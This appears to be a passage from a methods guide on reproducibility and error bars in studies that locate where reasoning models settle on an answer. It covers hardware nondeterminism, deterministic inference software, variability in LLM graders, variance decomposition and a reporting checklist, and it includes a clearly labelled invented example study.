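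### Accuracy and length under greedy decoding

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and three sets of programming problems. Two were reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The researchers ran each model in BF16, FP16 and FP32 under twelve hardware configurations, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048.

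The table gives standard deviations across the twelve configurations, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for length. Each length figure is the average of the standard deviations for individual questions.

| Model | AIME accuracy, BF16 | AIME accuracy, FP16 | AIME length, BF16 | MATH-500 accuracy, BF16 | MATH-500 length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student (Qwen) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
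| DeepSeek's 8B student (Llama) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9,349 | 1.59 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 119 | 0.94 | 124 |

In FP32, all the AIME figures were zero or practically zero. The paper's summary calls the 9.15 "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but it is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The lengths of the reasoning models' traces varied far more, perhaps partly because a greedy trace that loops in one configuration may finish normally in another.

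The traces also diverged early. For DeepSeek's 7B student on MATH-500, 99.6% of questions produced more than one text across the BF16 configurations, and the texts first differed after an average of 65 tokens. In FP16, 86% of questions produced more than one text, and the texts first differed after about 395 tokens. For FP32, the paper gives the share of such questions as 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.

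Averaging sampled runs made the 7B student's accuracy more stable. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 and calculated the average accuracy in each of six BF16 configurations. Across the configurations, these averages had a standard deviation of 1.72 points, which fell to 0.37 with 64 answers per problem.

### What this means for step locations

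Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues measured step locations, so we can only infer how they would be affected. If two greedy traces diverge after 65 tokens and differ in length by thousands of tokens, the answer may well settle at a different step in each. Even if it settled at the same token in both, its relative position would differ because the traces have different lengths. A greedy trace is one of several that the same model could have produced, depending on the GPU and the batch.

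Averages over many questions are probably more stable than the location of the commitment step on a particular question, because rounding has no obvious tendency to make commitment earlier or later. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied by only about 1 point even though nearly every trace changed.

Forced answers can also change when the trace stays the same. In the earlier six-step example, the log-odds for the final answer were −0.08 after step 2 and 0.08 after step 3. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the GPU type in BF16 typically shifted the gap between the top two logits by about 0.06, and many shifts were larger. A rule that selects the first correct greedy answer might therefore return step 2, 3 or 4 on different machines. The largest rise in probability, at step 5, would hardly change.

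Researchers can measure the effect of rounding by generating the greedy traces again with a different batch size and comparing the commitment step for each question. This takes only one extra trace per question and shows how much of the difference between greedy and sampled traces could come from rounding.

### Seeds, small benchmarks and other causes

Rounding is only one reason that results fail to reproduce. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They mostly sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9, except where they varied the decoding settings, so their results show other sources of variation in studies that do not use greedy decoding.

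| What they changed | Largest reported difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Much of the variation comes from small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, where one answer is worth 3.3 points. For DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points on AIME 2024 but 0.3 on the larger MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they lowered the limit on output length or left out the chat format that instruction-tuned models are trained on.

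The hardware effect is less certain than the table suggests. The AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 7B student differed by up to 6 points between five clusters. But its standard deviation between seeds was 6.3 points in the main results, so averages of ten independent runs would typically spread over 4 or 5 points even if the five clusters were identical. The software comparison used only three seeds per model. One model scored 26.6% with both evaluation programs, and the second model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

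This variation was large enough to change conclusions about training. Several papers had reported that reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models under the same conditions, most showed no significant improvement over the original student.

### Software that gives identical output

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published such a method in 2025, and two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on it. According to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode is still in beta. A single setting turns it on, and it also works for sampling with a fixed seed.

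These modes work better for some models than others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether all the logits for the next token were identical to the last bit when the software processed the same text in different ways. In one test, they changed the batch. In another, they had a model write a response, then gave a separate copy of the software the question and successively longer pieces of that response as input. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that matched when vLLM and SGLang both used the FlashAttention 3 attention code.

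| Software and mode | Llama-3.1-8B, batch changed | Llama-3.1-8B, text re-read | Gemma-3-4B, batch changed | Gemma-3-4B, text re-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| SGLang, default | 53% | 15% | 27% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The re-reading test matters for studies that cut traces. A model generates its trace one token at a time, but when a researcher feeds the cut trace back as a prompt, the software processes many tokens together and may add numbers in a different order. Re-reading can therefore violate the assumption of identical computation in Zhang and colleagues' proof about greedy continuations. But most mismatches would not change the greedy token, because even a difference in the last bit of one logit counts as a mismatch.

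Gemma-3-4B is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so the list is worth checking before relying on the mode. The choice of attention code also matters. When SGLang's deterministic mode ran with different attention code, only 3 of 384 re-reading comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B matched.

Identical output takes more computing time. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a task in the Thinking Machines test took 42 seconds instead of 26. That is about 61.5% more time and 38% less throughput, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% as the loss of throughput. The same paper reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes.

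Requiring deterministic output can slow a shared service more. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output also slowed the ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%. The paper's method instead generates text quickly, checks it against a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that doesn't match. A research group that runs its own model can more easily accept a slower mode, especially if the alternative is generating many extra traces to average out the differences.

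Batch invariance does not make different types of GPU produce the same results. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores most weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also fixes the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation. Across the three GPU types, it gave identical text on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and one problem differed in the twelfth. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. *CoRun* (2026) describes Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which keep results the same across different numbers of GPUs by fixing the order in which the GPUs combine their results.

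### Hosted models and graders

When researchers use a hosted model over the internet, the provider controls the hardware and the batches. This can affect a study even if the model under test runs locally, because many studies use a hosted model to judge answers or label sentences in the trace.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. The grader gave borderline answers different verdicts in identical runs, and in the worst case its verdicts over 20 runs split roughly evenly between pass and fail.

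In Tamba's 690 calls to models from two providers, setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent but did not eliminate inconsistency. Even with top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline answers still received inconsistent verdicts. Because all seven were borderline, this does not mean that 14% to 29% of all verdicts are unstable.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that some graders changed their preferences between runs at temperature 0. It points out that a changed vote may mean that the grader considers the two responses about equally safe. In that case, repeated verdicts reveal uncertainty that a single verdict would hide.

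Sampling adds more variation to individual scores, but averages can remain useful. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels, which made their ranking easy to preserve.

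Evaluators can no longer set the temperature for some models. According to Tamba, Anthropic has deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so evaluators can't use it to make them decode greedily. Accepted settings can change between versions, so researchers need to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model they plan to use.

An evaluator can still fix the prompt, the grading instructions and the output format, and set whatever decoding options the model accepts. Repeating each call shows how much the answers vary under conditions the evaluator can't control. It also helps to save every complete request and response with the date and exact model name, and to note any setting left at its default. On local hardware, the evaluator can also record the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the software version.

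The saved request should include the full text the model received, because software may add to the prompt. Llama-3.2's chat format, for example, normally inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' runs continued past midnight, the new date changed the prompts and caused up to 37.6% of outputs to differ between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

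## Sample sizes, error bars and what to report

A study might report that a model's answer settles, on average, 0.46 ± 0.03 of the way through its reasoning. The 0.03 could describe how much the average varies when the researcher samples new traces for the same questions, picks different questions or rewords the prompt. These sources of variation differ in size, and collecting more data to reduce one may not reduce the others.

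### Dividing the variation

Some questions are easy enough that the answer settles in the second sentence, while others take most of the trace. Let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation between questions, after averaging over all the traces a model might write for each one. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation between traces of the same question. If a researcher averages over $N$ questions with $K$ traces each, the variance of that average is

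$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{NK}$$

and its square root is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same division for accuracy scores.

If relative positions have a standard deviation of 0.20 between questions and 0.15 between traces of the same question, 100 questions with one trace each give a standard error of 0.025. Eight traces per question lower it to 0.021, but more traces cannot bring it below 0.020 because the error from variation between questions depends only on the number of questions. Using the same 800 traces on 800 different questions gives a standard error of 0.009.

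A researcher can easily get 0.009 by mistake, by treating eight traces of each of 100 questions as 800 independent observations. Miller warns against this pooling. Treating related questions as independent causes the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. A researcher who generates ten arithmetic problems from each template should therefore count the templates as the independent units.

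Estimating $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Q$ separately requires at least two traces per question. The differences between traces for the same question give $\sigma_T$. The variance of the question averages, minus $\sigma_T^2/K$, gives $\sigma_Q^2$.

Prompts add a third term. If $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between reasonable prompts and the study uses $P$ of them, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{NK}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}$$

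The table adds a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts to the example.

| Questions | Traces per question | Prompts | Standard error without prompt term | Standard error with prompt term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 800 | 1 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

With one prompt, eight times as many questions hardly help. Five prompts bring the standard error from 0.056 down to 0.034 without a single extra trace, since the researcher can use each prompt on 20 of the 100 questions. (The formula assumes that a rewording shifts all questions equally. If it shifts some more than others, there is a further term, which shrinks with more questions.)

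A study with one prompt can't estimate $\sigma_P$. Its error bar of 0.025 is correct for that prompt only, and the report should limit its claim to that prompt. Even five prompts give only a rough estimate. If their results have a standard deviation of 0.05, $\sigma_P$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.14.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and measured effects of wording on accuracy vary widely. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU. On a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while the choice of model judging the answers accounted for 43.8%. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes that preserve a question's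 meaning, such as typos and extra spaces. They ran each version once, so this share includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in its outputs to differences between repeated samples from one model. A researcher who runs each prompt once can easily mistake these differences for an effect of the prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot that combines several prompts, judges and settings to find out which of them matters before spending the main budget.

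The formula has no term for the decoding rule. Messing treats temperature as a fixed choice because a researcher chooses it deliberately rather than drawing it from a pool of equally good values. It is better to report greedy and sampled results separately, because an average of the two would describe neither.

### Which questions the result is about

The first term of the formula assumes the questions represent a larger population of similar ones. If the claim concerns only the 100 questions in the study, that term disappears, and the standard error for one prompt falls to 0.015 with one trace per question and 0.005 with eight.

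The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in a publication announced in its *New Report* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions they represent. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

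Rerunning a test on the same questions with new random seeds measures how much the score varies because the model's answers are sampled randomly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and points out that such reruns don't measure data noise, the variation from the choice of questions.

The results of Hochlehnert and colleagues show how much this can matter. Over ten seeds, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with the standard deviation of 4.8 points mentioned earlier. The average of the ten runs therefore has a standard error of 1.5 points as a measure of performance on those 30 problems. But if the 30 are a random draw from many similar problems, a single run at this accuracy has a standard error of

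$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287\times0.713}{30}}\approx0.083$$

or 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between seeds leaves 6.7 points for the choice of problems, which no amount of rerunning removes. As an estimate for similar contest problems in general, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Rollouts from one prefix

Rollouts add the sampling error described earlier. At a probability of 0.5, this error is 0.05 for 100 rollouts and 0.11 for 20. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues found that independent runs differed by about as much as expected from random sampling, with an average distance of 0.045 between runs and 0.044 within a run.

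Studies that locate a step in the reasoning compare neighbouring prefixes, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single estimate. With 20 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of the difference is 0.16, so a rise of 0.30 between two sentences could be noise. With 100 rollouts per prefix, it is 0.07.

The formula fails when all the rollouts agree, because it then gives an error of zero. Twenty unanimous rollouts are still compatible with a true probability of 0.86, which would produce them about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, it takes 29 unanimous rollouts to support a claim that the probability is above 0.9.

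If a study measures each trace once, the measured variation between traces already includes rollout error. Measuring some stored traces again with new rollouts would separate that error from real differences between traces. Adding questions averages out the random part of the error but can't correct a bias. For example, the first-match rule for sampled answers would still place commitment too early with a thousand questions.

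### Greedy reruns that agree

Repeated greedy runs may agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show how close they are to the sampled average. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly varies evenly from one-third to 1 across them. Sampled answers are 67% correct on average. Greedy decoding is right on every question where the probability exceeds one-half, which is 75% of the questions. On identical hardware and software, ten greedy runs would all score 75%, and the standard deviation between them would be zero.

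Greedy decoding also makes scores vary more between questions, because each question scores either 0 or 1. With 100 questions, the greedy average has a standard error of 4.3 points as an estimate for similar questions, compared with 1.9 points for the average over many sampled answers per question. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. Wang adds that averaging over samples and fixing the random seed both leave the expected score unchanged, while a lower temperature or a majority vote can change it.

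The same can happen with locations. If greedy traces tend to settle earlier than sampled ones, the greedy average could be 0.40 in every rerun while sampled traces average 0.47. The 0.40 is a valid description of greedy decoding, and reruns on different hardware are a useful check on rounding. But the spread between greedy runs doesn't measure uncertainty about how the model usually reasons, so it is a mistake to plot it as error bars for that.

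### Claims about a single question

Averages over many questions can be precise with one trace per question, because the differences between traces largely cancel out. A claim about a single question needs more traces. If the standard deviation between traces is 0.15, one trace can easily settle 0.29 before or after that question's average, and estimating the average with a standard error of 0.025 takes 36 traces.

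The average may also be a poor description. Suppose half of the traces use a shortcut and settle at 0.2, and the other half work through the cases and settle at 0.8. The average is 0.5, although no trace settles there. The standard deviation is now 0.3, so the same precision requires 144 traces. A list of the first ten locations would be more informative than the average.

### Confidence intervals

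A 95% confidence interval for an average over many questions is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only a few prompts, 1.96 is too small. If most of the error comes from differences between five prompts, the multiplier should be about 2.8.

For other statistics, the researcher can use the bootstrap, which resamples the questions. With 100 questions, the researcher draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps all its traces and its results under every setting. The researcher recalculates the statistic, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

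Resampling individual traces instead would repeat the mistake of treating 800 traces as 800 independent observations. A second round of resampling within each question is unnecessary, because the variation between question averages already partly reflects which traces were sampled. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for a median location or a ratio of two averages.

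Readers should check what a study means by "bootstrapping". Hochlehnert and colleagues use it for averaging over repeated runs of the same test, which leaves out the variation between questions.

### Comparing two models or two settings

If two models answer the same questions, the researcher should subtract their results question by question before calculating an error. Suppose both have the standard deviations in the example, and the correlation between their question averages is 0.5. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is:

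| | One trace per question | Eight traces per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pairing | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Paired by question | 0.029 | 0.021 |

Extra traces help more once the comparison is paired, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions and leaves the variation between traces. Wang found the same in real accuracy scores. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem from each model. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over several answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

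The same quantities give the sample size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, in a two-sided test with a 5% error rate, the number of questions should be about

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{0.05^2}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the example, that means 267 questions with one trace per model, or 144 with eight. The first design uses 534 traces and the second 2,304, so eight traces make sense only if suitable questions are scarce.

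### The spread of locations

An average location of 0.47 could come from traces that nearly all settle around the middle, or from a mix of traces that settle very early and very late. A histogram shows the difference. If there's no room for one, the quartiles and the shares of traces that settle in the first and last tenths are a reasonable substitute. Researchers should also report the standard deviations between questions and between traces separately, so that others can plan their sample sizes.

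Standard deviation and standard error are easy to confuse because either can follow a "±" sign. In the example with one trace for each of 100 questions, the locations have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their average has a standard error of 0.025. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state which of the two they report, how they calculated it and what sources of variation it includes, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For relative positions, a wide symmetric bar around an average near 0 would extend past the start of the trace.

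### Published advice

If there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32, which helps other laboratories reproduce the result but does not bring it closer to the sampled average.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They also ask researchers to allow long outputs, use each model's own chat format, match equivalent answers reliably, and release their code, prompts and outputs. Most of this advice also suits measurements of reasoning, but their advice to tune temperature and top-p separately for each model suits them less well. Tuning allows a fair comparison of the best accuracy that models can reach, but the most accurate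 setting may not be the one that produces the reasoning people will read.

Official guidance began to appear in 2026. In January, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and took comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The network tells evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k. It also asks for several trials per question, a measure of uncertainty, and a record of the model version, provider, code version and prompts.

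The International Network wrote this document for tests of what models can do, and it has no guidance on cutting a trace or forcing an answer. Evaluators should still follow its rule of adjusting prompts and settings on different questions from those in the final results. For step location, the rule also applies to the commitment threshold, because a researcher who tries five thresholds on the main questions can pick the one with the most striking result.

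### What to report

The following list adds the parts that are specific to measurements of reasoning.

1. Give the decoding settings for the traces and for the answers separately. For sampled traces, this means temperature, top-p, top-k, the order in which the software applies them, and the token limit. For answers, say whether they come from greedy decoding, sampling or the model's probabilities. "Temperature 0.7" alone could refer to either stage, and the same trace can have a different commitment step when the method of answering changes.
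2. Print every prompt, answer suffix and list of accepted answers in full, with the result for each. Otherwise readers can't repeat the measurement, or tell whether one unusual wording produced the average.
3. State the rule for dividing traces into steps and the unit of position, since both affect where commitment appears to fall.
4. Define commitment exactly, including any threshold, whether the answer has to stay the same afterwards, and when the researcher chose the rule. Different rules can select different steps in the same trace.
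5. Count the questions and traces that each filter removed, separately for each decoding setting, and include those that hit the token limit or never met the commitment rule. Hard questions produce more unfinished traces, so the remaining ones can make a model look more decisive than it is.
6. Give the numbers of questions, prompts, traces per question and rollouts per prefix, the standard deviations, and the sources of variation that the error bars include. If a language model judges answers or labels steps, Tamba recommends reporting how often its repeated verdicts disagree as well.
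7. Record the exact model, the software version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size. For a hosted model, record the provider and the dates. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or levels of numerical compression.
8. Recalculate the main measure under a second decoding setting and give the paired difference with its interval. Equal accuracy under both settings does not show that the commitment step stayed the same.

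Publishing the stored traces makes several of these items easier to check. For example, a reader who doubts the commitment rule can apply a different rule to the same text.

### An invented example

The study in this table is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. It measures where an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model settles on its answer to multiple-choice science questions.

| Item | Entry |
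|---|---|
| Decoding | Traces: temperature 0.6, then top-k 20, then top-p 0.95, limit 32,768 tokens. Answers: probabilities of the four option letters, rescaled to add up to 1, with no sampling. |
| Wording | Five prompts, with mean locations of 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.50. Main suffix: "Therefore, the final answer is". Two other suffixes on the same traces: 0.46 and 0.49. Full text in the appendix. |
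| Steps | Cuts after every sentence. Position in tokens, divided by all reasoning tokens. |
| Commitment | First cut where the trace's final answer has a probability of at least 0.9 and leads at every later cut. Threshold chosen on 20 other questions. |
| Exclusions | Of 1,000 sampled traces, 21 hit the token limit and 34 never met the rule. Of 500 greedy traces, 61 hit the limit and 14 never met the rule. No question filter. |
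| Repeats | 100 questions, each with two sampled traces per prompt. Standard deviation 0.20 between questions and 0.15 between traces. Quartiles of location: 0.29 and 0.65. |
| Main result | Mean location 0.47, 95% interval 0.42 to 0.52, including variation between questions, traces and prompts. |
| Software | Exact model and software versions in the released log. BF16, two A100 GPUs, batch size 32. |
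| Second setting | One greedy trace per question and prompt. On the 96 questions with usable traces under both settings, sampled traces settle 0.04 later, 90% interval 0.015 to 0.065. Equivalence margin 0.05, chosen in advance. Result: undecided. |

Most of the standard error of 0.023 comes from the questions, which contribute 0.020. Prompts contribute 0.010 and traces 0.005. These contributions combine as squares, so their simple sum exceeds the total. To narrow the interval, the researchers should add questions, and they could offset the extra sampling by drawing one trace per prompt instead of two.

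If all 55 excluded sampled traces counted as settling at the very end, the mean would rise from 0.47 to about 0.50, a change of more than one standard error. The error bar doesn't account for this because it covers only random variation among the traces that met the rule.

### A version for small budgets

The invented study uses 1,500 traces, but a smaller one could use 175. It would sample one trace for each of 100 questions, with each of the five prompts used on 20 of them. It would sample a second trace on 25 questions to estimate $\sigma_T$, and add a greedy trace on 50 questions, each with the same prompt as its sampled trace, to cover the second decoding setting. With the standard deviations assumed at the start, including 0.05 between prompts, the main result would have a standard error of about 0.034.

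If the paired differences in the comparison with greedy decoding have a standard deviation of 0.21, the 90% interval extends 0.05 either side of the average difference. The comparison could reveal a large shift, but it would almost never show that the two settings agree to within 0.05, and researchers should report this limitation.

Reading option probabilities takes the least compute of any way to obtain answers, because it needs no rollouts. For open-ended questions, a researcher could force greedy answers at ten cuts per trace, then choose a few traces at random and add 100 rollouts at two or three prefixes around the apparent commitment step. Two extra suffixes add a few tokens per cut and can be run on existing traces. The first five items on the list and the software record require almost no extra computing, so even the smallest study can report them in full.
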